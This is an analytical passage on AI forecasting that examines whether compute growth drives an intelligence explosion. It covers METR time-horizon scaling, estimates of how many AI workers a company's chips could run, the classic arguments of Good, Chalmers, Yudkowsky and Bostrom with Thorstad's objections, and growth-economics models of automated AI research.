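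In this model, the time horizon Y depends on effective training compute, A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. Experiments improve algorithmic efficiency as dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)E^λ, where E is experimental compute. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra experiments are more productive. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. When training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, the horizon grows at rate γ(1 + λ/β)g, where γ is the elasticity of the horizon to training compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves that of the horizon. For example, if compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, a horizon that would have doubled every 7 months would double every 14 months.

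To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 family and within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, with γ of about 0.45, so a tenfold increase in compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. The researchers don't regard the test as decisive, since it covers only two families.

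They estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year. For time horizons to double every 7 months with γ of 0.45, effective compute must grow about 14-fold a year, which leaves roughly 3.9-fold for training compute. Software accounts for about half of the growth in time horizons, measured in doublings of effective compute. The 95% interval for efficiency growth runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so software's share could be anywhere from a third to nearly three quarters. In their model, even this share depends on compute, because researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

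If compute growth slows as OpenAI's spending projections imply, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 if growth kept its past pace. At 80% reliability, the slowdown would delay the same milestone by seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If extra compute also becomes less effective as models get larger, as results for the largest models weakly suggest, the delay to a one-week horizon would grow from two years to seven.

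These forecasts can't count as evidence against a software intelligence explosion, because the model rules one out by assumption. It treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, so adding AI researchers without more chips would not speed up progress. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which human researchers contribute. Halving compute growth then reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, but that version assumes that staff numbers keep growing at their usual pace, so it also leaves out a sudden increase in researchers from AI.

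The strict link between compute and time horizons is also hard to reconcile with the recent speed-up, since total compute accelerated much less than time horizons did. This may be because developers moved compute to a more productive use. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. Until then, developers can increase the compute they spend on reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute. If this is right, part of the recent pace comes from a shift that developers can make only once.

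### Converting chips into AI workers

Compute can also run more copies of a model. To express this as a number of workers, researchers divide the output of a company's chips by the output equivalent to one person's working day. They usually measure output in tokens, the short pieces of text a language model reads and writes.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* starts from about 480,000 H100 equivalents that OpenAI used to run models in 2025. With some capacity idle, these chips could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate based on the number of ChatGPT messages gives about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settles on 19 trillion.

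The number of tokens in a working day is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a day's work. The table compares the results with a calculation based on brain hardware and with the estimate by Chan and colleagues.

| Basis of the estimate | Daily output of one company's chips | One worker-day | Number of workers |
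| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second | 10²⁵ operations | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations | about 100,000 |
| Speed of human thought | 19 trillion tokens | 240,000 tokens | about 80 million |
| Tokens used on software tasks | 19 trillion tokens | 0.8–8 million tokens | 2.4–24 million |
| Chan and colleagues | 10 trillion tokens | 500,000 tokens | 20 million |

Epoch AI combines the two token methods into a median estimate of 7 million AI workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The brain calculation gives about a seventieth of that median. So a comparison with brain hardware is a poor guide to how many AI workers a company could run, let alone what they could do.

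Chan and colleagues take their figure of 500,000 tokens from a benchmark of AI research tasks, where models produced that many on average in runs of up to eight hours. They allow for a tenfold error in each direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million workers. They conclude that one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas leading companies employ thousands.

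This conclusion assumes that AI systems have reached expert level in AI research and need about as much compute to run as today's systems. Neither assumption follows from the supply of chips. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Existing models used 500,000 tokens in a day-long attempt, but matching an expert's work could take a different number. If an expert-level system needed ten times as many tokens and each took ten times as much compute, the central estimate would fall from 20 million to 200,000. That would still be far more researchers than any AI company employs, but running them all would take the developer's entire inference compute, so it would have to stop serving customers.

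Seven million workers would be a small share of the world's workforce of more than 3 billion, but compute growth could change that quickly. If one company's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the 7 million would become 3.5 billion in just under seven years, even without more efficient models. These numbers describe a workforce only if AI systems can do the work. Until then, extra copies add capacity only for tasks AI can already handle.

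## The philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion

A large AI workforce speeds up AI research only if it can do the research well. The classic argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that AI has reached this point, and concerns what happens once AI systems design their own successors. Writers who have presented the argument disagree about whether it requires computers to keep getting faster.

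### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

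The first step is reasonable. A machine that designs better than the people who built it should be able to build something better than itself, and by the same reasoning, so should its successor. But the argument doesn't establish how big each improvement would be. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, even infinitely many generations add only about 21%.

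Good's argument doesn't rely on hardware trends, which matter to him only for building the first machine. He expected electronic pulses to become perhaps a million times as fast as the brain's, but thought the machine would probably also need to do a vast number of things in parallel, as the brain does. He guessed that simulating a whole brain might cost $100 billion, at $10 per artificial neuron.

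Good also thought it "fairly probable" that once someone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the spending would produce an ultraintelligent one. That now looks optimistic, because doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than a quarter of the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

### Chalmers's three premises

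The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
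3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

All three assume that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. Wars, shortages, bans or a lack of interest could stop them, and Chalmers considers a lack of will the most likely obstacle.

He gives two arguments for the first premise, neither of which relies on a trend in computing. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster.

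The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce cleverer children. Simulating brains isn't clearly extendible either, since a perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible. Compute trends help the argument most here, because capability has risen by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of training compute, over many orders of magnitude. The method behind today's models has therefore been extendible so far.

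The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, the gains don't shrink from one generation to the next. It needn't hold forever, because a hundred generations or fewer might be enough to reach AI++. As evidence, Chalmers says the difference in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

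In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very start of computer science, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains stay large through many generations. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Both objections are strong, and one favourable case doesn't establish a thesis about a long series of future machines.

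Chalmers treats the thesis as the key issue, and in a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries he was disappointed that none had concentrated on it. He also repeats a parody that a teacher suggested to him, in which a "superteacher" teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the limits of the human brain would eventually stop the process. Anyone who accepts Good's argument has to explain why designing AI is different.

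AI development may differ from teaching because engineers can change the system that does the designing, whereas teachers can't rebuild their pupils' brains. That makes repeated improvement possible, but it doesn't determine how large the gains will be.

Chalmers shows that the argument works for any ability that helps create systems with more of the same ability, such as programming, so it doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. Other abilities improve only if they correlate with programming ability or if better programmers can build systems that have them, so an explosion in programming ability could leave some of them unimproved.

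Chalmers rejects forecasts of human-level AI that extrapolate hardware trends, because he thinks software is the bigger bottleneck. But he does appeal to fast hardware to explain why AI++ would follow AI+ within decades. The Singularity Institute, which promoted research on the intelligence explosion, also suspected that AI was mainly a software problem. The distinction between hardware and software problems has since blurred, because the algorithms behind today's models work well only with a great deal of compute.

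His 2012 reply includes a fallback argument that uses speed as a premise. Even if human intelligence is near the highest possible level, he argues, faster and more numerous minds could have almost the same effect as AI++. He imagines a system that achieves in one second what hundreds of Manhattan Project scientists achieved in five years. Even if hundreds of copies worked together, each would have to think roughly 160 million times as fast as a person.

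### The speed explosion

The speed explosion described earlier, in which AI systems design the computers they run on, is a separate argument that does start from a hardware trend. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the calendar intervals of 2, 1, ½, ¼ ... years add up to four.

The total time is even shorter if the designers move to faster chips continuously rather than after each doubling. Their speed s then follows ds/dt = (ln 2/2)s² and reaches infinity after 2/ln 2 ≈ 2.9 years.

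This calculation assumes that the designers' thinking time is the only input to progress. The table shows how long successive doublings take if part of the work behind each one, such as manufacturing and testing, takes a fixed amount of calendar time however fast the designers think.

| Fixed part of each doubling | First four doublings (months) | Shortest possible doubling | Time for 10 doublings |
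| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24, 12, 6, 3 | no limit | 4.0 years |
| 1 month | 24, 12.5, 6.8, 3.9 | 1 month | 4.7 years |
| 6 months | 24, 15, 10.5, 8.3 | 6 months | 8.0 years |
| All 24 months | 24, 24, 24, 24 | 24 months | 20 years |

Any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity, because growth eventually becomes exponential. That growth may still be very fast. With a one-month delay, computers eventually become a thousand times as fast every ten months. So the length of the delay matters much more than whether there is one.

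The calculation also assumes that the trend holds in subjective time, the time the designers themselves spend thinking. The historical chart shows doublings per calendar year, achieved by human engineers who grew in number but didn't think any faster. It doesn't show how much thought each doubling took. If each doubling takes more thought than the last, the calendar intervals shrink more slowly. If the thought required doubles each time, it cancels the designers' extra speed, and every doubling takes two calendar years.

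Faster thinking also requires computers that finish a sequence of steps sooner, and doing more things at once is no substitute. Yudkowsky notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that single processors stopped getting faster at their earlier rate in 2004, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. More transistors can run more designers in parallel, but a hundred people can't always do in one year what ten people can do in ten years.

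Ray Solomonoff's original version counted researchers instead of speeding them up. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations:

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer-science community, including AI systems, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is annual spending on AI researchers, measured by how much of the original community it could buy in a year at the starting price. Solomonoff chose A so that a community of the original size halves the cost of computing every four years, and one twice as large halves it every two years.

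The community becomes infinite in finite time whenever R is positive. If spending initially buys the equivalent of a tenth of the human community each year, this takes about 11 years. Ten times as much spending shortens the wait to about four and a half years, and a tenth as much lengthens it to about 21. The wait changes far less than spending does because falling prices account for most of the growth.

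Solomonoff relied on the hardware trend twice, first to make the AI researchers affordable and then to keep costs falling while they worked. He called the continued exponential fall in costs the critical part of his equations. He admitted that expecting it to continue through technologies nobody had yet discovered was only a faith based on past performance. He took the infinity in his equations as a sign that they would break down, and predicted hundredfold growth instead.

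Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion can each happen without the other. Designers might get faster without becoming more intelligent, or each generation might be more intelligent than the last but no faster.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Singularity Institute, gave a brief version of the speed explosion argument in 1996, but later marked the article obsolete. In his 2013 paper, he asks more generally whether an AI system that uses its thinking to improve AI gets back more thinking than it put in.

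Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to k new ones. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. When k reached 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth therefore depends on both the size of the return and how soon the next round can begin.

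Yudkowsky describes three possible futures for AI. If k is well below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one and progress fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. If k is far above 1 and the gains are available immediately, an intelligence explosion follows.

Yudkowsky expects AI systems to prefer quick investments, such as rewriting their own code or renting more servers, to waiting years for new chips. An investment that returns 0.1% every hour, with the gains reinvested, grows about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold at the end of the year. For this reason, he explicitly avoids relying on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. His argument does not assume any hardware trend, although the AI system can use the computers that already exist.

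His main evidence that k could be high comes from human evolution. If intelligence became much harder to improve as it rose, each step should have taken evolution far longer than the one before. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This is weak evidence because, as Yudkowsky concedes, such steps are hard to quantify, and we can infer little from them about how hard improvement becomes beyond the human level.

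Chess offers better evidence that software alone can bring large gains. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, had a rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. But human programmers took many years to achieve this, so it doesn't show how quickly a program could improve itself.

Yudkowsky also questions what a hardware trend can predict once AI designs the hardware. He once asked Ray Kurzweil why his chart showed Moore's law continuing at the same pace even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky replies that the trend depended on how fast engineers worked, not on the passage of time, so much faster engineers should speed it up considerably.

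The economist Robin Hanson distrusts this kind of reasoning because it replaces a well-measured curve with quantities that nobody has measured, such as the difficulty of developing the next chip. His objection is a fair warning against precise forecasts, but it doesn't justify extrapolating the curve. If AI takes over the work that produced the trend, we can no longer use the trend to judge how fast progress will be, either to predict an explosion or to rule one out.

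### Bostrom's ratio and surplus hardware

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), describes the growth of a system's intelligence I with the equation

dI/dt = O/R

O is optimisation power, the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. The equation is true almost by definition, so the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on how O and R change.

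If optimization power (O) and recalcitrance (R) both stay constant, intelligence (I) grows by the same amount every year. If the system does its own research, so that O rises in proportion to I, and R stays constant, growth is exponential. If R also falls in proportion to 1/I, the equation becomes dI/dt = I² and growth is hyperbolic. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

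Bostrom uses the hardware trend as a premise to justify falling recalcitrance. He supposes that a roughly constant research effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, which is close to Moore's law combined with better software. Each doubling adds twice as many units of capacity as the one before for the same effort, so the effort per unit falls as capacity rises.

Thorstad objects that the effort wasn't constant and that hardware capacity isn't intelligence. He cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising and that Bostrom's model wouldn't produce even exponential growth.

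The rise in effort can't support this conclusion by itself. Doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-millionfold over the same period, so effort per additional transistor fell more than 100,000-fold, almost as steeply as Bostrom assumed. Thorstad's other objection is decisive. If each doubling of hardware adds a fixed number of points of intelligence, the effort per point rose eighteenfold. The same history therefore supports hyperbolic growth if intelligence is measured in proportion to transistor count, but a slowdown if each doubling counts as a fixed gain.

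Bostrom also argues that surplus hardware, or a "hardware overhang", could speed up the transition. If the right software arrives after powerful computers are already plentiful, the first human-level system can quickly be run faster or in many more copies. In that case, past growth in computing power has already created the surplus, so the argument doesn't depend on further growth.

A commenter in *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, a LessWrong discussion of the book, replies that such a surplus can be used only once and has probably been used up already. This is largely right for training. OpenAI and Anthropic together already used 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so taking over the rest would multiply their compute by five to seven, little more than a year's growth at the historical rate. The surplus may be much larger for running many copies. Epoch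 AI's median estimate is that the chips OpenAI used to run models in 2025 could do the work of about 7 million people, if the models were capable of that work.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but he rejects the assumption that it will then improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such growth is extraordinary, so believing in it requires extraordinary evidence, and a period of fast growth isn't enough. For example, a 1960 model fitted hyperbolic growth to world population and predicted infinitely many people by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected about 11 billion people by 2100.

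This is a good reason to doubt Bostrom's 18-month example, but Chalmers's argument requires much slower growth. If AI++ means a hundredfold increase in intelligence, ordinary exponential growth, doubling every four and a half years, would reach that in three decades. Even this growth would have to continue for almost seven doublings, though, and Chalmers gives little evidence that it would.

Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to over forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet crop yields grew more slowly. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help because the difficulty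 lies in the problems themselves.

Yudkowsky had already answered a version of this objection. Human engineers made computers exponentially faster even though their own brains stayed the same. They could not have kept up that pace if the problems had been getting hard enough to cancel out the advantage of ever faster designers. Their budgets grew, but Yudkowsky notes that computing power grew faster than the investment.

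Bloom's estimate of an eighteenfold rise in effort over about 21 doublings implies that each doubling took about 14% more effort than the last. In the speed explosion, each calendar interval would then be 57% as long as the one before, instead of 50%, and the whole series would last about 4.7 years instead of four. This rise in difficulty would therefore barely slow a speed explosion if thinking were the only input. Bloom's estimate doesn't measure how quickly AI software becomes harder to improve.

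Thinking isn't the only input, so Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks applies. A process can't run faster than its slowest necessary part. If nine tenths of the work behind an algorithm can speed up without limit and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times as fast. Better hardware also needs mines, factories and power plants, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

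Yudkowsky replies that an intelligent system looks for ways around an obstacle. If new chips take years, it can improve its software or rent existing chips instead. This works when the slow step has a substitute, and some steps may have none. Even a step with no substitute may limit an explosion without preventing it. If nine tenths of AI research became a hundred times as fast, research as a whole would be about nine times as fast, and progress that now takes three years would take four months. Such a limit rules out a singularity, but the speedup would still be close to an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues use the term, in which years of progress happen in months.

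Physical limits are the most certain of Thorstad's obstacles but the least informative about timing. Packing more transistors onto a chip produces more heat, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s, and that most of the others thought it had already ended.

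Chalmers accepts that there are physical limits, but sees little reason to think that human intelligence is close to them. Yudkowsky thinks minds a million times as fast as ours are physically possible, because signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light and each operation releases roughly a million times as much heat as physics requires. But this shows only that it's possible to improve on the brain, not how much further chips can improve or how quickly. Hardware has kept improving since the old trend ended, with computing power per dollar still rising by about 30% a year.

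Thorstad's last objection, which bears most directly on compute trends, is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. If intelligence behaves the same way, Thorstad concludes, even exponential growth in intelligence would require superexponential growth in computing power.

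The best reply concerns how intelligence is measured. Chalmers had pointed out that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. A chess rating is such a measure, because a fixed difference in points always corresponds to the same chance of winning. A steady rise in rating can therefore correspond to exponential growth in some other ability.

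Thorstad challenged believers in the singularity to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon now meets that challenge. In the tests by Whitfill and colleagues, the horizon grew more slowly than compute, as Thorstad would expect, but the horizon still grows exponentially if compute does.

Chalmers's argument also requires a system with twice the time horizon to be proportionately better at designing its successor. A time horizon measured mainly on self-contained tasks can't show that.

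## When self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

Growth economists can study self-improvement without first deciding how intelligence turns into better designs. They ask how much progress a given amount of research produces, and how quickly that progress shrinks as the easy discoveries run out. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed for the whole economy.

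### Jones's equation

Many theories of the early 1990s implied that more research would permanently raise the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, showed that this contradicted the record of industrialised countries, and modified the theory to fit. The equation is now usually written

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant.

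The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is ½, they make it only 1.41 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of technology takes 2^β times as long as the one before, so every doubling takes the same time if β is 0 and twice as long as the last if β is 1.

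Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δL^λ/A^β. If L is constant, this rate falls as A rises. The growth rate stays constant only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β, which means that technology grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. If r is ½ and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by about 2% a year.

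Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on factors such as population growth, which research policy can't easily change. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), he later argued that the United States had exceeded its long-run growth rate for over 50 years, partly because education levels and the share of effort going into research were rising. Growth could therefore slow markedly. He also named forces that could counter this slowdown, including AI that replaces people as researchers.

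### How much harder ideas get

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that β is positive. It finds that across many industries, products and firms, research effort rose substantially while progress per researcher fell sharply. Its most famous example is the eighteenfold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law.

Even so, r for chip density is around 5, because density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. The estimate is rough because it credits researchers with progress that also required more expensive factories. Still, it shows that ideas can get much harder to find while r stays far above 1. The prospects for an intelligence explosion depend on how fast ideas get harder to find compared with how fast technology improves.

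Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the wider claim that ideas are getting harder to find. They found that firms now get more patents for each unit of research input, and that the relationship between firms' patenting and their productivity growth has stayed fairly steady. The part of firms' growth that patents don't account for has declined. On this evidence, growth has slowed for reasons other than a shortage of ideas, so falling growth per researcher is weaker evidence that β is positive. This objection applies less to the estimate for Moore's law, because that estimate measures chip density directly instead of inferring progress from firms' growth.

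### Replacing researchers with compute

Suppose AI systems take over all AI research. The research workforce is then C × A, where C is the compute that runs AI researchers and A is algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. This assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run a model as much as the compute needed to train it.

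Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate of efficiency is δC^λ A^(λ−β).

Higher efficiency (A) makes the AI workforce larger, which multiplies the growth rate by A^λ, but it also makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by A^β. With compute fixed, growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means r is above 1. Growth is exponential if r is exactly 1 and slows if r is below 1.

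The table shows how successive doublings of efficiency behave when the first takes a year, λ is 0.6 and compute is fixed.

| r | First four doublings (months) | Time for 10 doublings | Time for infinitely many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12, 18, 28, 42 | 122 years | never |
| 0.8 | 12, 13, 15, 16 | 16.7 years | never |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | never |
| 1.5 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
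| 2 | 12, 9.7, 7.9, 6.4 | 4.7 years | 5.3 years |

When r is below 1, each doubling of efficiency in this equation takes longer than the last. Writers often say that progress "fizzles out" in this case, but efficiency still grows without limit.

The value of r alone doesn't determine how strongly growth accelerates. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes only 7% less time. The difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly in the second case, but extra researchers also add less.

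Human researchers can't produce this feedback, because better algorithms don't create more people. Chan and colleagues note that the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow 100-fold. At the current pace of efficiency improvements, an AI workforce could grow that much in months or years without new chips.

Even so, full automation isn't enough to make progress accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues use this result to correct Good's argument. If r is 0.5, each machine helps build a better successor, but progress still slows.

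Full automation may not be necessary either. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, some research tasks always need people, and these tasks limit total research output however many AI researchers there are. But their share shrinks as AI improves, which raises the limit. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is ½, unlimited AI labour raises research output at most 100-fold when AI can do 90% of tasks, and at most 10,000-fold when it can do 99%.

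For acceleration to last, then, both the supply of AI labour from a given stock of chips and the ceiling set by the human tasks have to more than double each time cumulative research doubles. Fast progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other. A company could make its AI researchers a thousand times cheaper and still see its research slow down if AI wasn't learning to do the remaining human tasks quickly enough.

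### When compute keeps growing

Analyses of a software intelligence explosion usually hold compute fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is one example, from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In reality, companies keep buying chips. Suppose compute grows at a constant continuous rate g and r is below 1. Efficiency growth then settles at

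g × r/(1 − r)

The fraction is the sum of a series. One doubling of compute doubles the AI workforce, which eventually leads to r doublings of efficiency. These enlarge the workforce again, which leads to r² more doublings, then r³, and so on. If r is 0.5, the series 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... adds up to 1, so efficiency doubles once for every doubling of compute. If r is 0.8, the sum is 4, and efficiency doubles four times.

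The table shows the resulting annual growth of efficiency for three growth rates of compute given earlier.

| Annual growth of compute | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3-fold (chip sales, 2022–2025) | 3.3-fold | 119-fold | 46,000-fold |
| 2.5-fold (additions since 2024) | 2.5-fold | 39-fold | 3,800-fold |
| 1.4-fold (after budgets stop growing) | 1.4-fold | 3.8-fold | 21-fold |

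Growth of 119-fold a year would be extremely fast, but it would still be exponential and would take a long time to reach. Suppose λ is 0.5, r is 0.8, compute grows 3.3-fold a year, and efficiency is tripling each year when AI takes over the research. After two years, efficiency is growing about 11-fold a year. After six years, it is growing about 79-fold a year, and algorithms are more than 40 million times as efficient as at the start. Something the equation leaves out, such as a limit to how efficient algorithms can be, could easily slow growth before then.

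When r = 1, the effects of A cancel out and the growth rate of efficiency is δC^λ. Since compute grows exponentially, so does this growth rate, and efficiency grows doubly exponentially but remains finite at every date. With λ at 0.5 and compute growing 3.3-fold a year, the growth rate rises by about 80% a year.

When r is above 1, growth accelerates even if compute is fixed, but it accelerates much faster if compute grows. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.25, and efficiency is again tripling each year at the start. With fixed compute, efficiency in the equation becomes infinite after 9.1 years. This takes 5.5 years if compute grows 1.4-fold a year, and 3.1 years if it grows 3.3-fold.

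### Does growing compute make an explosion more likely?

If a software intelligence explosion is possible with a fixed stock of chips, exponential compute growth might seem to make one even more likely.

A short calculation appears to refute this. Effective compute is C × A, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of compute and efficiency. Exponential growth in compute adds only a constant to this sum, so any acceleration has to come from efficiency. Growth in compute is therefore unnecessary for an explosion if efficiency accelerates by itself, and doesn't help if it doesn't.

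The conclusion is nearly right, but the calculation treats efficiency as independent of compute. More chips run more AI researchers, who find better algorithms. Exponential compute growth can therefore make efficiency accelerate for years, as in the example where efficiency growth rose from threefold to 79-fold a year. When r is below 1, this acceleration is temporary, because growth levels off at the rate in the table. When r is above 1, efficiency would have accelerated even without growth in compute. Steady compute growth turns exponential efficiency growth into lasting acceleration only when r is exactly 1.

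So compute growth hardly affects the chance of *self-sustaining* acceleration, which by definition has to continue without compute growth. It can still affect the chance of an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues use the term, because their usage depends more on how fast progress gets than on whether acceleration lasts forever.

Software progress can speed up greatly even if r is 1 or less. Suppose automation suddenly makes the research workforce 100 times as large, λ is 0.5 and compute then stays fixed. Progress immediately becomes ten times as fast. If efficiency had been tripling each year and r is 0.5, the first year brings as much progress as 3.4 years at the old pace, and progress slows to that pace after about 20 months. If r is 0.8, the first year brings 6.3 years' worth, and the slowdown takes six and a half years.

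Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also expect the explosion to fade eventually, and try to estimate how much AI progress happens first. They give a probability of about 60% that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that they would compress more than ten years into less than one. These are years of total progress at recent rates, including the part that came from compute. They think compute will probably still be growing at the time, which would bring further progress.

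These equations apply only once AI can do the research, and larger training runs are one way to reach that point. Growth in compute can therefore make an explosion happen sooner without affecting whether r is above 1. Once AI does the research, further compute growth could matter more than the equations imply if experiments also need more chips.

### Superexponential growth without a singularity

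In Jones's equation with AI researchers and fixed compute, any superexponential growth leads to a singularity. Ord argues that this follows from the particular equation and is not true of feedback in general.

Ord writes the equation as dA/dt = kA^r, so his r is the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, not the ratio λ/β. The two pass 1 together but otherwise differ, so an estimate of one can't be used as an estimate of the other. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

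Ord also points out that A measures efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He suggests that the equation therefore gives something of a lower bound on progress, because AI researchers could also choose to build more intelligent systems. That is true only if additional copies are as useful as the equation assumes. If they are worth much less than better researchers, the equation could overstate progress.

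To see what a singularity requires, replace kA^r with any function f(A). Going from A to a slightly higher level A + dA takes dA/f(A) units of time. Adding up these intervals all the way to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

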